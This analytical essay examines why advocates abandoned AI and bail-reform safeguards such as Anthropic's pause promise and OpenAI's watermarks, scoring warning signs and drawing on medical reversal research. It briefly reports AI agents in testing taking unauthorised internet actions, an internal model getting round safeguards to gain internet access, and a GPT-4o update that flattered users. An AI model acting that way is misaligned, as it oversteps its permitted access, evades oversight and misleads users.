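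Altman had even less evidence when he turned against government approval, because the United States had never set up a licensing agency for AI. OpenAI's worry that people could evade watermarks wasn't new either, since Aaronson had acknowledged the problem in 2022.

In the cases of RLHF and content filters, by contrast, advocates kept supporting the safeguard after evidence of harm emerged. After a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI added tests but did not promise to stop training on users' reactions. Most of the researchers who showed that toxicity filters wrongly flagged African American English tried to repair the filters. Evidence of harm was therefore not enough to produce a reversal, and Altman's reversal suggests that an advocate can change position without evidence that the safeguard has failed.

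### Did advocates who bore no cost change too?

Watermarking offers the best comparison. Aaronson and OpenAI's leaders knew the same weaknesses in the watermark, but only OpenAI had customers to lose, and Aaronson still wanted it released. Inventing the watermark may have made him loyal to it, but the difference still suggests that cost or competition led OpenAI to withhold it.

In the bail case, advocates changed their position even though they did not bear the burden of using the tools. Courts ran the tools, and the institute risked losing a funder by rejecting them. Five defence lawyers' organisations had already moved in the same direction in *Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019). The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA) kept a more favourable view, and its *Pretrial Assessments* (2024) reports that most studies found no bias or disparities in the tools.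 This view also fits NAPSA's interests, because staff at the agencies it represents might have to change how they work if courts dropped the tools.

Many groups that shared the institute's goals had already rejected the tools, so it could have lost influence among those groups if it had kept promoting the tools. Pechmann and Hinkel (2026), in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, count political influence as well as money as a material interest. By that definition, even a non-profit with nothing to sell can act from self-interest, although nothing the institute published shows that it did.

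Among outsiders, Williams and Freund came to view Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise more favourably, while others thought the company had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the Wall Street Journal oversimplified by blaming competitive pressure, but that its explanation didn't seem wrong. Since the case for withdrawal persuaded some people with no stake in the company, Anthropic's leaders could well have believed it too, though they might still have kept the promise if it had been easy to keep.

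### Did the position turn back when incentives did?

OpenAI's return to text watermarks is the clearest case of a reversal that followed a change in competitive conditions. The watermarks were still easy to evade, but the EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content now applied to OpenAI's rivals as well.

The returns to open weights fit the same pattern, since they came while the companies' models were growing more dangerous.

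Anthropic's partial return in autumn 2026 is harder to interpret, because the evidence and the incentives both changed. In early September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic and OpenAI had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after AI agents in testing environments took unauthorised action on the internet. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recent months had convinced him that prevention needed time to catch up with what models could do.

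But slowing down had also become more attractive. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that leaders at the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, less than two months before the midterm elections. Legislators were eager to act, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. A company in front can also keep its lead if everyone slows down, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

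David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, proposed a way to separate the motives. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour them. Anthropic's November delay met at least part of that challenge. OpenAI's September delay is weaker evidence because it followed a security failure. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, an internal model had got round safeguards to gain unauthorised internet access.

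Anthropic's delay shows that the company would give up some competitive advantage when no rule required it to, though not how much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice because of outside pressure.

Anthropic had also blamed an unfavourable political climate for the February rewrite. That climate improved during the year, and Amodei noted in November that a White House accord called for putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Yet Anthropic hadn't restored the promise by early December. A few months is a short time to rewrite such a policy, but the delay is some evidence against politics being the main cause.

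The Pretrial Justice Institute never returned to its earlier position, even when it ran short of money in 2025. The more encouraging results from Utah came in 2026, after volunteers were due to take over the organisation, so its position since then is weak evidence of whether new findings could have changed its view.

### Who pays for the safeguard

The biggest difference among the cases is that the institute gave up a tool that other people ran, while the companies gave up restraints on themselves. The burden a safeguard placed on its advocate could explain every company reversal and the shelved watermark, but it can't easily explain the institute's reversal.

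This explanation also fits the safeguards that companies kept. RLHF made products better, so developers had a commercial reason to repair it. Filters against biological weapons cost Anthropic some business from scientists, but the company found its early protections affordable, and some competitors adopted similar filters. OpenAI, by contrast, feared that users would leave if it watermarked text and a competitor didn't. This suggests that companies can tolerate a moderate cost if their rivals share it. Google is a partial exception because it watermarked text before any law required it.

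Rivals do sometimes follow voluntarily. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. This can spread practices that help with hiring and require little sacrifice, but it's less likely to spread a promise to stop work. Other companies copied Anthropic's framework, yet Anthropic still cited the threat of careless rivals as a central reason for dropping the promise.

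Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so a company that cites the race as a reason to loosen a safeguard may have helped to speed up that race.

The institute's lack of a financial motive doesn't make its decision wiser. An organisation that spends no money on a safeguard may also lose nothing when the safeguard is dropped. If dropping a risk tool led to worse decisions, accused people would bear the consequences and the institute very few of them.

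### What research on policy advocates predicts

Political scientists have studied reversals like these for decades. In the 1980s, Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the advocacy coalition framework, which explains policy as a long contest between groups of allies who share beliefs. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) describes three layers of belief. Deep core beliefs are basic values, policy core beliefs concern the main questions in one field, and secondary beliefs concern narrower matters. A bail reformer might believe that the state should rarely jail unconvicted people, that courts should therefore end money bail, and that a risk score is a good way to replace it.

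The framework predicts that advocates will give up secondary beliefs before they admit weaknesses in their policy core. The institute fits this prediction well, because it dropped the score and kept its opposition to money bail. Anthropic seems to fit too, because it dropped the promise to pause, and nine months later Amodei wrote that the company's theory of how it could make AI safer "remains the same today".

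This success is weaker evidence than it looks. A safeguard is usually a means to a larger aim, so choosing cases in which people dropped safeguards already favours the prediction. People can also disagree about which beliefs were central, as they did over Anthropic's pause.

Another prediction is that allies and opponents in a major dispute stay much the same for about a decade. Altman's case fits this badly. He moved from requesting government approval to opposing it in two years, and whether a government may stop a release is hard to dismiss as a secondary matter. The institute changed its position on the tools in just over two years, but it may not have changed sides, since many opponents of the tools also wanted to end money bail. Earlier tests were also mixed. Weible and Nohrstedt report both stability and defections, while Schmid and colleagues found that most of the few studies tracking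 coalitions over time showed stability, even after large shocks.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's framework also predicts that leaders of groups with a public purpose have less freedom to change what they say than leaders of groups with material interests. The cases loosely fit this prediction, since OpenAI changed direction on open weights more than once and the institute reversed only once. But Pechmann and Hinkel dispute it. In a study of German policy on munitions dumped at sea after the Second World War, they found that both kinds of group could be constrained when expressing their own kind of belief but more flexible when engaging with the other kind. If that holds for AI companies, they can adopt the language of safety fairly easily, so what they agree to pay for is better evidence of a change than what they say.

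The framework is more accurate about learning. It predicts that opponents learn from each other more readily where there are accepted data and theories, and that they learn mostly about secondary matters. There is much more data on risk assessment than on licensing or pausing. Neither side of the risk assessment dispute gave up its main conclusion, but defenders of risk assessment came to accept that official records carry some bias, and the institute accepted that judges who use the same records by instinct are less transparent.

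Weible and Nohrstedt also describe a "devil shift", the tendency to exaggerate opponents' power and malice. This is a reason to be cautious about the most cynical accounts of the companies' motives, particularly those from people who oppose the companies' policies.

All these predictions may fit AI poorly. In *New issues on the agenda*, Ingold, Wiget and colleagues point out that researchers developed the framework for mature policy fields, and ask whether its hierarchy of beliefs also holds for new issues such as hydraulic fracturing. Disputes over frontier models are even newer, and many of the people involved haven't had a decade to show stable beliefs.

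### Where the cause cannot be determined

The institute's reversal could have come from disappointing results, new aims or new leaders. Internal drafts or minutes might distinguish these causes if they showed whether the same leaders changed their minds as the results came in.

OpenAI's motive for keeping GPT-3's weights closed in 2020 is also ambiguous, because the decision served both revenue and safety. Its motive for secrecy about GPT-4 is clearer, because Sutskever ranked competition first among the reasons.

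The timing of Altman's reversal on government approval doesn't show whether politics, foreign competition or both drove it, because Trump took office and DeepSeek published R1 on the same day, 20 January 2025. OpenAI had also opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, so the prospect of costly rules may already have been changing its position.

Anthropic could have reversed its position because of what it would lose by pausing, how its rivals were behaving, or a sincere judgment that stopping alone would make the world less safe. Its explanations differed in emphasis. The company's announcement gave three reasons, while a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, cited "heightened competition".

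In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block releases. This favours the explanation based on rivals, because such a power would restrain Anthropic too. But a company risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass. Anthropic's lobbying on a bill that was close to passing and would delay its next model would be much better evidence.

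## Whether such reversals can be seen coming

Reversals might be predictable even where their cause is unclear, just as a lender can predict defaults from missed payments without knowing why borrowers missed them. Each of the seven safeguards drew early warnings, which make the reversals look predictable in hindsight. But such warnings are useful for prediction only if they are rarer among safeguards that kept their support.

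### Six warning signs

An outsider could try to answer each of these questions before anything goes wrong:

1. Can the advocate rewrite or end the safeguard without anyone else's consent?
2. Does keeping it make the advocate delay, restrict or give away a product, at a cost that grows as AI improves?
3. Does it fail in its purpose unless others adopt it too?
4. Do supporters and critics lack a measurement that both accept as showing whether it works?
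5. Has a particular group it should protect, or someone on that group's behalf, complained that it does harm?
6. Has the advocate already relaxed it in public?

Early advocates sometimes pointed out these weaknesses themselves, and either of two 2023 texts gave readers enough to answer yes to the third question. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* presents policies like Anthropic's as a first step that developers could take on their own, and predicts that voluntary commitments won't be enough to contain the risks. Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the idea, agreed that October in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

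### Scores for ten safeguards

The table covers the seven cases, plus three safeguards that their advocates still support. For each reversal, the answers use only what was public the day before. For text watermarks the cut-off is August 2024, when news broke that OpenAI had shelved its own, and for the rest it is early December 2026.

| Safeguard | Can change it alone | Growing cost | Needs others | No agreed test | Protected group objects | Already relaxed |
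|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reversed* | | | | | | |
| Risk assessment tools | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Open weights (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Government approval | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Promise to pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| *Not reversed* | | | | | | |
| RLHF | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Toxicity filters | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Text watermarks | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
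| Published safety frameworks | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Weapons filters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

Some of these answers are debatable. The Pretrial Justice Institute gets no mark on the third question, about needing others, because a county could use a risk score whatever its neighbours did. But the scores also depended on judges following them, and Kentucky's judges mostly didn't. Under a looser version of the question, the Institute would have received a mark.

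Government approval has no mark for "already relaxed". OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 nine months before Altman's "disastrous" remark, but its stated objection at the time was still compatible with wanting a national licensing agency. That opposition looks like an early weakening now because we know what Altman said later.

Insiders could have judged Anthropic's promise with much better information than outsiders, who had to rely on the small changes in versions 2.0 to 2.2. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, recalled that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, more than a year before the company published it.

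### The safeguards that kept their support

According to *The current state of RSPs*, a little more than a year after the idea of published safety frameworks appeared, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had something like one, and several other companies had promised to follow. Williams and Freund say the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Because the law now requires some of that support, its survival is less impressive than if it were purely voluntary.

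The frameworks are a useful comparison because Anthropic's promise to pause was part of one. Anthropic wrote the promise and the reporting duties in the same document and had the same power to amend both. In February 2026 it dropped the promise and expanded the reports. The two rows of the table differ only in the column for growing cost.

Advocates of outside evaluation have also kept supporting it. OpenAI, for example, still wanted independent audits after it stopped asking for licences. An audit that can't block a launch burdens a company much less than a licensing requirement does.

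Weapons filters have five of the six signs, as many as the promise to pause, yet Anthropic has extended them. One reason may be that they make it possible to sell a model at all. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* recounts how Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview, said it was too dangerous to release publicly, and two months later released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails. Without the filters, Anthropic might not have been able to sell Fable.

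These safeguards may also be too new for their advocates to have repudiated them. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, about a year and a half ago, and the fastest of the four reversals, Altman's, took two years.

### Why a common sign can predict almost nothing

Studying only the reversals can make early criticism look like a stronger warning sign than it is. Suppose advocates reverse their position on 20 of 100 safeguards within five years. Critics had called 16 of those 20 (80%) inadequate when they were new, but they had said the same about 56 of the other 80 (70%).

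| | Reversed | Kept | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics called it inadequate | 16 | 56 | 22% |
| They did not | 4 | 24 | 14% |
| All | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Learning that a safeguard had such critics should raise the estimated chance of a reversal from 20% to 22%, which is hardly worth the trouble of finding out. A sign present in only 12 of the reversals but in just 8 of the survivals would raise it to 60%. The general rule is

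odds of reversal given the sign = odds beforehand × (share of reversals with the sign ÷ share of survivals with the sign)

The starting odds of a reversal are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The presence of critics multiplies the starting odds by 80/70, to 0.29, while the rarer sign multiplies them by 60/10, to 1.5. A sign with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, however many reversals have it.

Here is the same calculation for the ten real safeguards:

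| Sign | Reversed (of 4) | Not reversed (of 6) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can change it alone | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Growing cost | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Needs others | 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| No agreed test | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Protected group objects | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Already relaxed | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Every reversed safeguard had the fourth sign, the lack of an agreed test, but so did most of the six safeguards that nobody reversed. The first sign, that a company can rewrite its own safeguard, was more common among the safeguards that nobody reversed. Critics of Anthropic's policy correctly complained in 2023 that the company could rewrite it, but the same was true of all six. This may be entirely because most AI safeguards are voluntary. It's also possible that a company that can quietly adjust a safeguard has less need to repudiate it.

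Only growing cost separates the reversals from the other safeguards at all well, and the evidence for it is weak. If four of ten safeguards have a sign and the four reversals fall at random, at least three of the reversals will have it about 12% of the time (25 of the 210 ways to choose four safeguards from ten). With six signs, it wouldn't be surprising if one looked this good by chance. If another scorer decided that outside evaluation also delays launches, the 12% would become 26%.

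The sign also failed for the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had no product to delay. Its reversal would have been hard to predict from this list, because the two signs it did show, no agreed test and complaints on behalf of the people it meant to help, also appear in cases where advocates did not reverse their position.

The idea that cost matters came from studying these same reversals, so they can't test it independently. Weapons filters could provide an independent test. If designing drugs with AI becomes a large business, blocking biology will cost Anthropic more every year, and if cost is a reliable sign, the company will eventually give up the central part of the filter. Letting approved scientists through wouldn't count, because the filter would still block everyone else. If Anthropic still has the filter after several years of rising cost, the sign deserves less trust.

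### Did Yudkowsky call the policy empty in advance?

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was and misremember what they expected. A dispute after Anthropic's rewrite shows how hard it is to correct for this when nobody wrote the prediction down.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent pessimist about AI, wrote that he had never given Anthropic's policy any credence. He asked others to update and "not always be surprised in the same direction", meaning that they should notice he had been right to call the policy empty. Mowshowitz quoted the remark approvingly and awarded "Bayes points", or credit for good forecasting, to everyone who had said the commitments wouldn't hold.

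A commenter on Mowshowitz's post then asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand. The closest thing the commenter had found, searching with AI help, was Yudkowsky's remark that failing to keep testing an AI as it grew would be a relatively undignified way to die. In the same remark, Yudkowsky asked whether any company besides Anthropic would take up such testing, which comes close to praising Anthropic. The commenter also found general arguments from MIRI that tests can't prove a model safe, but these imply only that the policy was insufficient, which is a weaker claim than calling it empty.

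Someone else replied that Yudkowsky had made several predictions of this kind in 2024, in a long conversation with Anthropic staff at LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers. More than 30 people were present for the conversation. The first commenter objected that this was a two-year-old memory from a witness with a conflict of interest, and that nobody could now say exactly what Yudkowsky had predicted, how confident he had been, or what else he had predicted that day. By the end the two nearly agreed that people who were in the room should give him credit and that a few more witnesses would help, but that most readers had little evidence to judge by.

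Yudkowsky may well have said it, and nobody owes the public a written record of their private doubts. But when someone asks others to trust their forecasts, those people also need to see the forecasts that person got wrong.

His scoring method also fails for promises with no end date. He told readers to count only final outcomes, and to ignore promises not yet due and debatable signs of hope. That is sensible for a promise with a deadline, but Anthropic's policy had none. It could end only by being dropped, so the years in which it held would never count. A fair record would also include the protections that Anthropic turned on in May 2025.

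What people did put in writing was mostly milder or vaguer than "empty":

- On 25 October 2023 simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, objected that the framework allowed companies to oversell and underdeliver.
- The same autumn Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* that no laboratory's policy was close to adequate but that some were importantly better than others.
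- A participant in *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*, an early dialogue, called Anthropic's policy an IOU on the most important questions, and thought this was probably acceptable.
- Before 2026 a commenter on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* set out the cynical view that companies revise such policies so as to avoid triggering measures they don't want. A reply mostly agreed that the policy was toothless, but said that Anthropic's employees didn't see it as public relations.

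The last of these comes closest to what happened, but picking it out of hundreds of comments now relies on hindsight.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who thought there was a substantial chance that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would force a pause. In *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them to pause*, traders bet on whether Anthropic would delay scaling for at least a month because of those commitments. Habryka and Hubinger disagreed about this, and were to resolve the market by consensus. Traders put the chance at 21% at one point, 11% later, and close to zero by April 2026.

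The traders were right to doubt that a pause would come, but that didn't mean they predicted the reversal. Anthropic could have avoided a pause by getting its protections ready in time, which would have been a success for the policy, or by rewriting the promise. The price put the chance of a pause at 11%, and the remaining 89% covered both outcomes, so nobody could tell from it how likely a rewrite was.

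### How medicine counted its reversals

Medical researchers have avoided much of this by starting from a list that doesn't depend on how things turned out. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed every original article that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. For each, they asked whether it concerned a medical practice, whether that practice was new or already in use, and whether the result was positive or negative.

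Of 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested one that doctors already used. In 146 of the 363 (40%), the practice was no better than a lesser alternative, which the researchers called a reversal. In 138 (38%) it was better, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive. Without the 138, readers couldn't tell how often established practices fail when tested.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues extended the method to three journals, two from 2003 to 2017 and the third from 2011 to 2017. Of the 3,017 randomised trials they examined, 1,644 tested established practices, and 415 of those looked like reversals. The team then searched for later reviews of the evidence and dropped the 19 reversals that these contradicted, leaving 396.

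One of these concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots after a stroke. Clots formed in 10% of patients who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't, while 5% of wearers and 1% of non-wearers had adverse events. Doctors had adopted the stockings as a protection and had a plausible reason to expect them to work.

Two reviewers judged each article independently, and a third settled any disagreement they couldn't resolve through discussion. Four physicians then checked every reversal. This process limits the influence of one person's enthusiasm for finding reversals but can't eliminate it. Later evidence reviews confirmed only 53% of the 396 reversals, and for the rest, such reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist.

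*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* reports a similar count for cancer. The share of tests that ended in a reversal differs widely among the three studies:

| Articles covered | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three leading journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
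| Leading cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

So even medicine has no single reversal rate that a forecaster could use. None of these figures gives the share of all medical practices that don't work, because researchers have more reason to run a trial when they already doubt a practice, and journals choose which results to publish. But each figure has a known denominator, unlike the seven AI cases.

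### What a count of AI safeguards would need

Few AI safeguards go through anything like a randomised trial, though the Utah study of risk scores is an exception. A count of reversals would therefore have to track what advocates say and do, which is messier evidence than a trial result.

A test of whether reversals can be predicted would need a rule for choosing safeguards that ignores what later happened to them. The White House commitments of July 2023 are one possible starting point. Seven companies each made eight promises, giving 56 entries, most of which have never been in the news. The list could also include every safety framework and every rule that a company has requested in testimony.

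For each entry, someone would have to record the safeguard's date, exact wording and central part before anyone has a reason to dispute them. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told Time, in an interview Mowshowitz quotes, that he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn" when it withdrew the promise to pause.

Two people should then score the warning signs independently, without knowing the outcome. Hiding the outcome would be difficult for famous cases but easy for most of the 56. They would check each entry at fixed intervals and record revisions, lapses, reversals and returns separately. Safeguards should also be compared at the same age, since an 18-month-old safeguard has had less chance to fail than a five-year-old one.

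A count like this would have to be fairly large. If advocates reversed within five years on 40% of safeguards with a given warning sign and 15% of those without it, researchers would need about 50 safeguards of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even though it is big by the standards of social science. The real number would be higher because the 56 White House promises aren't independent. A single election or breakthrough by a rival could change many of them at once.

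### What an advocate could write down at the start

Before that study is done, anyone promoting a safeguard can say what result would change their mind, and saying so takes very little effort at the time.

In November 2017, the Pretrial Justice Institute could have written, for instance, that it would stop promoting risk scores if, by the end of 2019, fewer than half the places using them had cut their jail populations by 10%, or if racial gaps in detention hadn't narrowed in most of them. The states and counties would have supplied the figures. The institute's reversal in 2020 would then have been much easier to interpret, because readers could have seen whether the results had missed these targets or the institute had changed its priorities.

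Mowshowitz made a promise of this kind about his own scepticism. On 1 April 2026 he wrote that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period, in a way that was importantly costly, he would have been wrong and would say so publicly, and he asked readers to remind him. Eight months later Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks. Mowshowitz had not said how long a pause must last to count as extended, so his promise can't settle whether this delay qualifies.

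The threshold in Habryka and Hubinger's market was a month, and the six-week delay exceeded it. But the delay also had to result from the security commitments of October 2023, which Anthropic had withdrawn by then, so it almost certainly doesn't count. Precise wording can help both sides tell what the answer is, even if it feels unsatisfying.

Thomas thinks the if-then approach disappointed partly because it was extremely hard to set sharp, sensible thresholds years ahead. A sharper threshold might not have resolved Anthropic's doubts in 2026, but with a rule for unclear cases, the company would have known what to do about them. It could have written in 2023 that if it was still unsure after three months, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, or that it would publish its doubts and carry on. With either rule, readers could have judged much better how far to rely on the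 promise.

Written thresholds also help advocates notice when their own views are changing gradually. Chris Painter of METR worried that without thresholds that trigger an alarm, danger could rise slowly in a "frog-boiling" way, with no single moment that alerts anyone. A safeguard can also weaken gradually. A reader who compared each version of Anthropic's policy only with the one before would have seen little to object to until version 3.0. Comparing every version with the original makes cumulative changes easier to see and takes only a few more minutes.

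It matters who decides whether the result has arrived. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, wanted evidence to play a larger part in decisions to abandon medical practices, but warned that committed supporters of an entrenched practice may distort that evidence. Karnofsky described a similar pressure inside Anthropic. An advocate could reduce this pressure by naming an outside judge or by choosing a statistic that someone else already publishes.

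A company's expectations of its rivals may be the most useful thing for it to write down. Mowshowitz argued that a commitment that depends on what others do should include that condition. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky maintained that Anthropic's policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but in 2023 that warning covered only an extreme emergency. Anthropic could instead have promised to pause alone for up to three months, and for longer only if its two closest competitors also paused. That would have been a smaller promise, but staff, critics and governments could have planned around it.
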